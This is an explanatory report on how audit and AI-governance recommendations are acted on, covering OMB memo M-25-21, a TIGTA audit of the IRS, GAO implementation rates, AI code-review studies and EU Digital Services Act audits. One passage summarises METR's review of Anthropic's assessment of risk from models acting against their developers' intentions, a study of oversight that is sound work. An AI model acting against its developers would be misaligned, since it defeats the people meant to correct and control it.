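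The IRS has planned an AI tool that could support such checks. According to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, it would work inside the agency's software delivery process, checking the code that configures cloud computers for compliance failures and security problems, then writing "audit-ready narratives" for employees to review. The Treasury inventory also mentions "bounded decisions" by the tool, with people accountable at every level. The tool was not yet in use in January 2026.

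One cost of blocking is that false alarms stop work. Suppose every release has to pass 43 checks, and each check wrongly fails a sound release 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of sound releases that at least one check blocks is:

1 − 0.99⁴³ = 0.35, or 35 percent

Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent per check would reduce this to about 4 percent. A check that is accurate enough for a report, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, may therefore be too inaccurate to block releases.

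Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right and how much harm they prevent. As a rough rule, a block pays off if:

p × H > D

Here p is the probability that a failed check reflects a real problem, H is the harm from releasing the system with that problem, and D is the loss caused by delaying the release. In the earlier example of 200 controls, 17 of the tool's 35 flags were real problems, so the harm would have to be about twice the loss from delay to justify blocking the release. In the better-run organisation, with only four deficient controls, it would have to be about seven times the loss. It therefore makes sense to block releases only for serious risks and to record minor failures in the register.

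The other drawback is that exceptions can become routine. If most blocks are false alarms, an approver who signs every request will usually be right, and may stop reading the requests. As with ordinary reviews, the bank can't detect this from the approval rate, so it would have to re-examine a sample of signed exceptions. It could also give each exception an expiry date. And it could look at which checks produce the most exceptions, since either those checks or the practices they block probably need to change.

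An organisation needs to set a date by which a system that is already running must comply or stop, because blocking new releases does not affect it.

### OMB's rule for federal agencies

In memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI. Agencies must safely stop any use that doesn't comply.

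AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things, even if a person makes the final decision. The safeguards are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users or the public to give feedback. Someone in the agency who wasn't involved in developing the system has to review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments then go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official has to sign.

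OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept these risks, and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the results of the AI's work. These officials know the system well, but they also have the most to lose from stopping it. The independent reviewer can warn them but not overrule them.

Waivers are much harder to get. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant one, and the officer can't delegate the decision. The officer must explain in writing why, for that specific system, a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, but agencies should still apply the safeguards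 where practicable.

These rules bind agencies but create no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system probably couldn't use the memo to have it switched off. The rules also don't cover AI in national security systems. A commenter on the previous version of the memo questioned whether OMB could legally order agencies to stop using AI, and OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported the requirement.

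### What agencies did at the deadline

The stop rule changed what some agencies did. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development. These are the agencies' own accounts, and some don't match their published records. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.

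Other agencies reclassified high-impact uses, which removed them from the rule. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, one of them Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system, and its one remaining high-impact use still didn't meet every requirement. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory.

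Exceptions granted by waiver were very rare. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

Relabelling may be more attractive than a waiver because it takes less work. An official can decide that a use isn't high-impact, even if it falls into a category OMB presumes to be, by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation. The agency has to publish a summary of this decision too, and the chief AI officer can reverse it, but nobody has to renew it every year. Some of the new labels are probably right, since an AI assistant that drafts office emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

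The Department of Health and Human Services is a more worrying case. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the department labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high impact, compared with 59 percent at Veterans Affairs. It had also dropped the stricter category for a system that analyses data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. The inventory isn't detailed enough to show whether the department misclassified anything, and the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

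Central guidance can also narrow the high-impact category. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants, or quality control before a job offer, probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Whether that is right depends on how heavily hiring staff rely on the output, which is hard to judge from the label.

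### The tax inspector's audit of the IRS

In September 2026 TIGTA published an audit of how the IRS had applied M-25-21. The audit covered AI systems and was not itself AI-assisted, but it followed a finding through most of the same steps. TIGTA examined five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS select its workload. All five drew on a data warehouse that, according to its web page, should not be used in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

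ExecutiveGov reports that two of the five uses had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21, the current rules. Four of the five had no records of data quality testing. Five uses are too few to represent the IRS's inventory, which had grown to 225 by December 2025.

IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and judged it suitable. They may well have, but nobody else can confirm it without records. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, managers agreed that better documentation would help but hadn't made standard procedures a priority. They also said that as of July 2026 the Treasury Department, the IRS's parent department, had not sent them guidance on implementing the memo.

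TIGTA made two recommendations to the IRS's chief data and analytics officer, and the IRS agreed to both. One was to adopt standard processes for checking and documenting data quality. The IRS said it had done this on 13 July, before the report came out. A closure check would still need to show whether staff have applied the new processes to the four uses without records.

The other recommendation was to complete impact assessments that meet OMB's requirements. The IRS promised them for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, about seven months after OMB's deadline. M-25-21 required the IRS to stop any high-impact use that had no assessment by that deadline, unless it had a waiver. The IRS seems to have set a later date for the assessments without stopping the uses or having a waiver. Its promise describes the uses as still deployed, and neither ExecutiveGov nor FedScoop mentions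 a waiver or a shutdown.

Nobody had publicly confirmed by early December 2026 that the IRS had met the November deadline, though the agency may have finished the assessments without announcing it. An older TIGTA evaluation, *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*, gives some reason for caution, because the federal website Oversight.gov lists both of its recommendations as open. One was for the same IRS officer to speed up creating a governance structure for AI. The IRS introduced an AI governance policy in February 2026, but an agency can adopt a policy well before its auditors are ready to close the finding.

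## How often audit recommendations are carried out

An implementation rate is the share of audit recommendations that organisations have carried out. Auditors use it to judge whether their work leads to fixes, but two audit bodies with the same record can publish very different rates, depending on which recommendations they count, how long they wait before checking, and who decides that a fix is complete.

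### How an implementation rate is built

Suppose the bank's auditors made 30 recommendations in 2023 and 20 in 2026. At the end of 2026, the register looks like this:

| Status | Made in 2023 | Made in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, and an auditor has confirmed it | 21 | 4 |
| Fixed according to the manager, but nobody has checked | 0 | 6 |
| Partly fixed | 3 | 0 |
| Dropped as no longer relevant | 4 | 0 |
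| Open | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

The bank could use this register to report any of the following rates:

| What the bank counts | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed fixes, both years | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Confirmed and claimed fixes, both years | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Confirmed fixes, 2023 only | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Confirmed and partial fixes, 2023 only | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| The same, leaving out dropped recommendations | 24 of 26 | 92% |

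The 70 percent figure is probably the most useful because managers have had about three years to act and an auditor has confirmed each fix. The 50 percent figure is too low because it includes some recommendations that are only a few months old. The 92 percent figure is too high because it counts half-finished work as finished and excludes the four dropped recommendations. A manager can get a recommendation dropped by doing nothing until the bank retires the system it concerns.

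Real figures vary just as much. Government Executive (2019) reported on 1,122 recommendations that GAO made to the Pentagon from 2014 to 2017. The Pentagon had implemented 464 of them, GAO had closed 63 that were never implemented, and 595 were still open. The 464 implemented recommendations were 41 percent of the total, but 88 percent of those closed. GAO's own rate for the Pentagon was 67 percent, probably because GAO counted only recommendations that were several years old.

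A closed recommendation may not have been carried out. In a 2008 review of its work on the Pentagon, GAO used the label "closed-not implemented" both for recommendations that no longer applied because circumstances had changed and for those the Pentagon did not intend to implement. These made up 10 percent of the 2,726 recommendations in the review. The Pentagon had implemented 62 percent, so counting every closed recommendation as implemented would have given a rate of 72 percent.

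Counting partial fixes can also raise the figure. By March 2025, Congress and federal agencies had fully addressed 1,460 of the 2,049 recommendations in GAO's work on duplicated and fragmented programmes, and partly addressed another 130, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*. Including the partial fixes raises the rate from 71 percent to 78 percent.

### Who decides that a fix is complete

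GAO generally follows up on its recommendations at least once a year and says it examines documents to establish what an agency has done. The Auditor General of New Brunswick (2025), in Canada, relies more on managers in the audited departments to confirm their own progress, though it may do extra work on some high-risk areas in the fourth year. It reports that departments had implemented 100 percent of its 2021 recommendations by August 2025. The departments may have implemented them all, but the rate would be the same if a few managers had reported a fix too early.

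Asking managers can also make an organisation look less responsive than it is. FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026) describes a test in which GAO auditors posed as members of the public and reported problems that could keep disabled people from using agencies' websites or forms. By May 2026, 14 of the 23 agencies had fixed the problem but 19 had never replied, so at least ten had fixed it without replying. GAO cautions that the results may not represent how an agency handles all its feedback.

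Even a confirmed fix doesn't prove that the audit caused it. Some of those 14 agencies might have repaired their pages anyway, for example during a routine update. An implementation rate counts all fixes made after a recommendation, including any that would have happened without it.

### What GAO's rate shows

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress but can't order them to act on its recommendations, so the share they implement is a useful guide to how often agencies follow nonbinding advice. From fiscal 2020 to 2023, agencies implemented between 75 and 77 percent of its recommendations within four years. In fiscal 2024, that share fell to 70 percent.

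For fiscal 2025, GAO reported that agencies had carried out 77 percent of its recommendations, but it had started measuring this after five years instead of four. GAO explained that agencies keep working on recommendations in the fifth year, and that in the past this had added about 4 percentage points to the rate.

The 70 and 77 percent figures seem to describe the same recommendations, those GAO made in fiscal 2020, measured a year apart. If so, the increase doesn't show whether agencies have become more responsive to newer recommendations, but it does suggest that many fixes come late. An auditor who stopped checking after four years would have missed about one in eleven of the fixes made by the end of the fifth.

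An implementation rate above 70 percent is impressive for a body that can only advise, but GAO has advantages that most auditors lack. It publishes its recommendations, sends letters to the heads of departments, and reports to the legislature that sets their budgets. A high rate also does not necessarily mean that agencies are making the most important changes, because any audit body with a target like GAO's 80 percent has some reason to recommend things that managers are likely to accept.

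GAO guards against this by marking some recommendations as priorities, because they could save a lot of money or prevent serious mismanagement, for example. Progress on these has been much slower:

| Agency | Priority recommendations open in 2025 | Implemented by mid-to-late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Homeland Security | 39 | 5 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 29 | 2 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 14 | 1 |
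| Department of State | 13 | 6 |
| NASA | 3 | 0 |

Five agencies together implemented 14 of 98 priority recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or 14 percent, over periods of roughly 11 to 17 months. GAO sent priority letters to 31 agencies in 2025, so these five may not be typical. The figures come from HSToday (2026), TechTarget (2026), ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026), GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026).

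This 14 percent can't fairly be compared with the 77 percent, because the agencies had much less time. The priority list also contains only open recommendations. Agencies complete the easier ones sooner, so the list tends to make them look worse than they are. Still, Veterans Affairs completed only two of its 29 priority recommendations in a year despite an overall rate of 88 percent, so a high average can coexist with little progress on the most important recommendations.

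The list of priority recommendations can also shrink without much progress. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's list went from 14 to six, but the office had implemented one. GAO had removed the priority label from eight others and added one new priority recommendation.

The type of fix probably explains much of the difference in speed. In September 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to Veterans Affairs to fix specific privacy and cybersecurity weaknesses. According to TechTarget, the department had carried out nine of them by May 2026. Its unfinished priorities include replacing its electronic health records, a project that began in 2018 and that the department expects to complete by 2031. An implementation rate that counts small fixes and large projects equally depends mostly on how many of the recommendations were small.

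### Recommendations about AI, and inspectors general

GAO (2023) made 35 recommendations after finding that federal agencies had not met all the legal requirements for managing AI. When GAO (2026) announced its fiscal 2026 results, it said agencies had acted on recommendations to improve their oversight of AI, but didn't give a number. Some remain open. In testimony to Congress about AI at Veterans Affairs, GAO listed one recommendation to update the department's AI inventory as not implemented. In the IRS audit described earlier, the agency also agreed to a fix, and it is hard to establish whether the fix was completed.

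Newer recommendations show that an agency's agreement is a weak measure of whether it will act. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies weren't regularly collecting and sharing what they had learned from buying AI. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports that all four agencies agreed to update their policies. An auditor can confirm a new policy by reading it, but would need much longer to find out whether buyers have begun to share lessons and make better purchases as a result.

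Comparable figures for inspectors general, the auditors who work inside individual agencies, are harder to produce. A 2019 law requires agencies to tell Congress each year which public recommendations from GAO or their inspector general have been open for more than a year, as POGO's *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* explains. But GAO found that agencies reported in different ways, and some said the requirements were confusing or open to interpretation. Calculating a rate also requires the number of completed recommendations, which a list of open ones doesn't include.

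Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, calls unimplemented recommendations a lost opportunity to improve government. Many surely are, but others are out of date or would cost more than the problem they solve. The ideal implementation rate is therefore below 100 percent, though nobody can say how far below without judging the recommendations one by one.

### When software makes the recommendation

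Software developers have studied automated advice for much longer than auditors have. Before a change becomes part of a program, its author usually submits it as a "pull request", and colleagues or automated tools comment on it. Like audit findings, these comments are usually only advice, but researchers can often see whether the code changed afterwards.

The best-known result comes from *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019), which describes how Facebook introduced Infer, a tool that looks for bugs in code without running it. The team first ran Infer in batches on existing code and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported bugs to developers. Developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed that fewer than a fifth of Infer's reports were false alarms. When the team had Infer comment on new changes during code review instead, the fix rate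 rose to more than 70 percent.

Distefano and colleagues explain the difference partly by timing. A developer can quickly fix a bug in code they are already working on, whereas someone who gets the same report months later has to stop other work and remember how the code functions. Ownership also matters, because a new change has an author waiting for approval, while it is often hard to tell who should fix an old bug.

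The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two sets of bugs may have differed. A product already works despite its old bugs, so developers might reasonably consider them less urgent than new ones. But the jump from almost nothing to 70 percent is so large that timing and ownership probably account for a good part of it.

Tools based on language models have since produced mixed results. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied one company's review bot and found that developers implemented 73.8 percent of its comments. However, the average time to close a pull request rose by about 42 percent after the bot was introduced, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although trends differed among the company's projects.

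Results from public projects are less favorable. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined more than 22,000 review comments in 178 code repositories and found that the tools varied widely in how often their comments led to changes. Developers were more likely to act on comments that were short and included code, and on reviews they had requested themselves. A language model helped determine whether developers had addressed each comment, so any mistakes would affect the measured rates.

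*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared 88,011 code suggestions from AI agents with 25,673 from people. Each suggestion contains replacement code that a developer can add directly to the program. AI agents made suggestions in 57 percent of their review conversations and people in 21 percent of theirs. Developers adopted the agents' suggestions significantly less often, so making a fix easy to accept evidently does not ensure that developers will use it.

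Suggestions that aren't adopted haven't always been neglected. In a sample of 383 that developers hadn't adopted, many were wrong, and in other cases the developer had solved the problem another way. An audit register that records only whether managers followed recommendations can also make recommendations look neglected when they weren't. For example, if an auditor recommends a new bias test for a lending model and the head of lending replaces the model with one that has already passed the test, the problem is gone, but a strict count would still list the recommendation as not implemented.

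*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI agents took part in an average of 93 percent of pull requests in projects that had adopted AI reviewers early, and 76 percent in projects that had adopted them gradually. "Review smells", which are signs of poor reviewing practice, also became more common in the early adopters, so more automated advice doesn't seem to guarantee more careful review.

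### Why code is easier to fix than governance

A code review comment usually goes to the person who wrote the code and can change it. The fix might be three lines long, and automated tests can show within minutes whether it broke anything. Governance findings rarely have all these advantages. To start testing its lending models for bias every year, a bank might need money from one executive, data from another department and a specialist it hasn't hired. An auditor would then have to wait a year or more to see whether the tests continued.

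Code reviewers also have leverage that auditors often lack. Answering review comments helps a programmer get a pull request approved, but a manager whose system is already running gains little by answering an audit report quickly. The high fix rate at Facebook may therefore partly reflect the pressure to get changes approved rather than the tool's persuasiveness.

Some governance findings, such as a missing log setting, an expired access permission or an outdated model description, resemble bugs because they may have one owner and a quick test. For these, the bank could copy Facebook's approach and show the finding to the developer who is preparing a new version of the model, instead of adding it to a quarterly list. This would probably help less with a finding that nobody has the authority to stop a harmful system, because the developer can't solve that problem.

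### Audits that name companies

Outside auditors can't see a company's register of findings, but they can sometimes repeat their own tests. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was the first such audit. It measured how often commercial software from three companies misidentified the gender of people in photographs. The software did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

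| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate at retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies had released new versions. In the retest, Raji and Buolamwini also examined software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent. This suggests that being named put pressure on the three companies, and that their improvement wasn't just part of an industry-wide trend. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit, and the named companies may already have been planning improvements.

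The audit succeeded partly because it gave each company a single number that outsiders could understand and check, and that the company could improve by changing its software, without reorganising anything. It also helped that people the companies didn't control did the closure check, by retesting the software. But the retest showed only that the software had become better at one task, not whether customers were using it fairly.

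Birhane and colleagues found that few of the audits they reviewed had this kind of success. They link an audit's effect to its design, methods and institutional setting, and treat communicating the results as a separate stage of the audit. Outside auditors can choose a target for the public's benefit, but they may face retaliation or attacks on their methods when they publish. Amazon, for instance, publicly disputed Raji and Buolamwini's method.

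Whether an audit's recommendations are carried out probably also depends on what was audited. Some of the academic audits in the review examined a single product, and others examined a dataset or an algorithm that many companies might use. A product has an owner who can fix it. If an auditor finds offensive labels in a public dataset, its creators can correct their copy, but companies that have trained models on the old version would each have to decide what to do.

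### Outside reviews of frontier developers

A few reviews of leading AI companies are closer to governance audits, because the reviewers assess how a company judges its own risks. One of the clearest records is for gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Because users could retrain the models for harmful purposes, OpenAI first did this retraining itself to estimate how dangerous they could become in biology and cybersecurity. It then asked outside experts to criticise its method.

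According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11 of the experts' 22 recommendations. It acted on nine of the 12 that the experts had called highly urgent (75 percent), but only two of the other 10 (20 percent). Unlike in the GAO figures, the most important recommendations were carried out more often than the rest. The company responded by clarifying its paper, running new analyses and improving some of its tests.

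OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the count, which few companies do. But OpenAI itself decided which recommendations it had acted on, and "acted on" could mean anything from running a new experiment to address a doubt about safety to making a sentence clearer. A more informative record would list all 22 recommendations with OpenAI's response to each, and let the reviewers say whether the response satisfied them.

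METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

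This review shows a problem with measuring advice by how often it is carried out. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, so a summary that recorded only the agreement would omit the criticism, which is the most useful part. The best test of the review's influence will be whether Anthropic's later risk reports use stronger methods, though someone will still have to work out whether METR's criticism was the reason.

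### The missing figures for AI-assisted governance audits

No public dataset appears to track findings from AI-assisted governance audits through to confirmed fixes. Each of the nearest comparisons has an important limitation. GAO's figures track recommendations for years, but those recommendations are made by people. The code studies track recommendations made by software, but the fixes are small and quick. OpenAI's count concerns a company's judgement about risk, but it covers one review, and the recommendations came from human experts.

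These rates would be a poor forecast of what the bank's head of lending will do with a list of recommendations from a new audit tool. The 77 percent for GAO reflects five years of follow-up by an auditor that Congress listens to, and the 70 percent at Facebook reflects developers who were waiting for approval.

A useful dataset would record the number and severity of findings as well as the share fixed, because rates alone can mislead. Suppose an auditor reads five of 40 files and confirms four problems, and managers fix three of them. With an AI tool, the auditor covers all 40 files and confirms 30 problems, and managers fix 15. The implementation rate has fallen from 75 to 50 percent, but managers have fixed five times as many problems. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the 15 were and whether the longer list delayed work on a severe problem.

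A company could collect some of this evidence by randomly sending half of the findings an auditor has already confirmed to the person preparing the next release and adding the other half to a quarterly list. Six months later, other auditors who didn't know which group each finding was in would check whether the fixes worked. If the true fix rates were 70 and 50 percent, the company would need about 93 findings in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Many organisations won't have 186 suitable findings in a year, so several would have to agree on common definitions and pool their results.

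## The duty to implement or explain: audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit and to account for any recommendations they do not act on. When OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations about gpt-oss, no law required it to account for the rest.

These audits are useful as a comparison for AI-assisted ones because both their recommendations and the companies' answers are public. The comparison is limited, though. The audited services run on algorithms, but the Act doesn't require auditors to use AI, and so far auditors have relied heavily on inspecting documents and questioning staff.

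### What Article 37 requires

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, can designate a service as "very large" once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By the end of August 2026 it had designated 28, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. The yearly audit has five steps:

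1. The company hires an independent auditor and gives it access to the relevant data.
2. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation that applies to the service: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
3. Where an opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timeframe for them.
4. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the company adopts an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it has done or will do. If it doesn't follow a recommendation, it must justify this and describe any other steps it has taken to comply.
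5. The company publishes both reports within three months of receiving the audit, and may remove confidential details.

In 2025, for example, the accountancy firm EY found that Google Shopping gave users no concise overview of its product ratings policies. EY gave a negative opinion on compliance with the relevant obligation and recommended adding an overview by 28 February 2026. Google promised to do so in its implementation report.

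A company that refuses a recommendation and gives its reasons complies with Article 37. If it is still breaking the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). But the Commission has to establish the breach itself, and the auditor's opinion doesn't bind it.

### Google's and X's answers in 2025

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. EY assessed 352 obligations across the five services and found that Google complied with 331 (94 percent). All five still received a negative overall opinion because, under the Commission's audit rules, a single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative.

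Google objects that this standard doesn't show how well a service is doing, and it is partly right. EY gave Maps, Play and Shopping a negative opinion on one obligation because 2 of the 30 decisions it sampled didn't tell people how to challenge them. That is an error rate of 6.7 percent, above the limit of 5 percent. A service with a true error rate of 3 percent would have about a 23 percent chance of two or more errors in a sample of that size. But the 94 percent figure, like any unweighted compliance score, doesn't show how serious the failures are.

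EY made 19 recommendations, if one addressed to several services counts once. Google's answers fall into these groups:

| Google's answer | Recommendations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already done | 8 | Play restored the option to report illegal e-books in its Android app |
| Promised | 5 | Shopping will summarise its product ratings policies |
| Will consider, review or assess | 6 | YouTube will assess 23 documents that are missing in two official EU languages |
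| Refused | 0 | |

Thirteen of the 19 recommendations were accepted, which is a good result, though most of the 19 were small. The six vaguer answers show a weakness in the duty to implement or explain. EY had told YouTube to publish the 23 documents in the missing languages, and YouTube replied that it would assess them and then act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". YouTube neither committed nor refused, so it gave no reason.

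Some of the vagueness came from EY's wording. In three of the six cases it had recommended only that Google "consider" a change, which a company can do without changing anything. YouTube did explain its doubts about one of these changes, which would let people without a YouTube channel report illegal content from the page itself. It pointed out that they could already use a form in its help centre.

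The implementation report from X (2025), the social media company formerly called Twitter, contains no refusals either, in this case because its auditor, BDO, had made no recommendations. In each of the report's ten entries, X wrote "not applicable" under the recommendation, the planned measures and the reasons for not implementing them. X's refusals came a year earlier, when it had a different auditor.

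### How X replaced its auditor

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting. The Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023, partly over its "systemic risk" duties under Articles 34 and 35. These require a very large service to assess risks such as spreading illegal content, harming children or distorting elections, and to take reasonable measures against them. FTI judged X's compliance with these duties despite the investigation, and gave negative opinions on both the assessment and the measures.

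Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that no service other than X received a negative opinion on these duties. FTI reported basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but didn't produce the assessment. X's policy was to leave more borderline posts up but limit how far they spread. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, because leaving the posts up could also create risk.

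X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, it gave three reasons: the Commission was still investigating, the scope of the duties was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

The last reason has some merit, because a company could spend money on changes that the regulator later rejects. But it doesn't apply well to FTI's main complaints. The Act lists recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and data practices among the factors a service must assess, so the Commission was unlikely to object if X assessed them more thoroughly. Albert calls the conflict argument a weak excuse.

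X then hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised auditors that, in many cases, they should not give an opinion on an obligation the Commission was already investigating. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 obligations:

- On 10, including the main systemic risk duties, BDO gave no opinion because the Commission was investigating them.
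- On 14, it checked only the design of X's procedures, because X reported no events that would have put them to use.
- On the other 51, its opinions were positive or positive with comments.

The group of 14 includes the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X reported no such case in ten months, which is surprising for a platform of its size, though it may deal with these users under its own rules instead. BDO's overall opinion was negative, but only because of the 10 obligations it hadn't judged.

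Albert concludes that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinions. This is an inference, since X hasn't published its reasons, and changing auditors is legal and can protect independence. But the change left X with no recommendations to respond to.

BDO argued that it should withhold its opinions because the Commission might have evidence BDO hadn't seen. Auditors may also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that Article 37 contains no exception for matters under investigation, and that FTI showed an auditor could judge them. His reply is persuasive because an auditor's opinion always rests on the evidence available at the time, and an investigation is a reason to examine a matter more closely.

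### The fine of December 2025

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The fine was for breaches of transparency duties. Among other failings, X's public database of advertisements lacked essential information and was hard to access. The dispute over systemic risk was a separate matter.

The Commission based the fine on its own findings, and BDO's report could have added little to them. About three months earlier, BDO had withheld its opinions on the advertising database and on researchers' access to public data because the Commission was investigating both.

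The fine led to a stricter duty than Article 37 imposes. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the two problems, and The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that an independent auditor will check the result. X must carry out any recommendations from that audit in full, so it can no longer refuse them and explain why. The Board for Digital Services, which coordinates national regulators, considered X's plan, including its audit arrangements, insufficient. X has six months to make the changes before it submits the audit, so the result is unlikely before 2027.

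### Why negative opinions became rarer

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. Negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent of obligations, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed, from 84 percent in the first round to 83 percent (19 of 23) in the second.

The overall opinion barely moved because it is so easy to fail. Google's services had about 70 obligations each. If each obligation had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative opinion, the chance that a service would avoid all of them is:

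0.94⁷⁰ = 0.013, or about 1 percent

The rate would have to fall to about 1 percent per obligation for half of the services to avoid a negative opinion. Negative opinions are concentrated in some services, so a few others do better than this calculation suggests. The live-streaming site Stripchat had a positive overall opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

The fall from 11 to 6 percent could reflect real fixes, changes of auditor, withheld opinions or the addition of new services.

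There is good evidence that platforms fixed some of the problems auditors found. Nine of Google's 21 negative findings in 2025 concerned problems from the first audit that Google had corrected by the end of the second. They still counted as negative because the problems had existed for part of the year. Across all services, KPMG found no negative opinions on recommendation algorithms in the second round, compared with 13 to 25 percent in the first, depending on the duty. Other results got worse. Negative opinions on how platforms notify people of their decisions about reported content rose from 15 to 43 percent.

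Changes of auditor probably explain less of the drop, because only two of the 19 services audited in both rounds, X and the online marketplace AliExpress, changed theirs. If FTI had given X negative opinions on 30 percent of its obligations, X, as one service of 19, would have contributed about 1.6 percentage points to the first round's 11 percent. It contributed nothing to the second round's 6 percent.

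Withheld opinions are harder to assess. KPMG's percentages for positive, positive with comments and negative opinions add up to 100, so they leave out obligations that auditors didn't judge. X therefore has a negative rate of zero in KPMG's figures. If BDO had given negative opinions on all 10 obligations it didn't judge, X's rate would have been 13 percent. But auditors also withheld opinions in the first round, including on 14 obligations for Facebook and six for TikTok. Withholding would help explain the fall only if it became more common or spread to weaker areas, and KPMG doesn't give a first-round total to compare.

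New services can't explain the whole fall. Four of the 23 services had their first audit in 2025. If those four had received no negative opinions and the other 19 had stayed at 11 percent, the average would still have been about 9 percent, assuming similar numbers of obligations.

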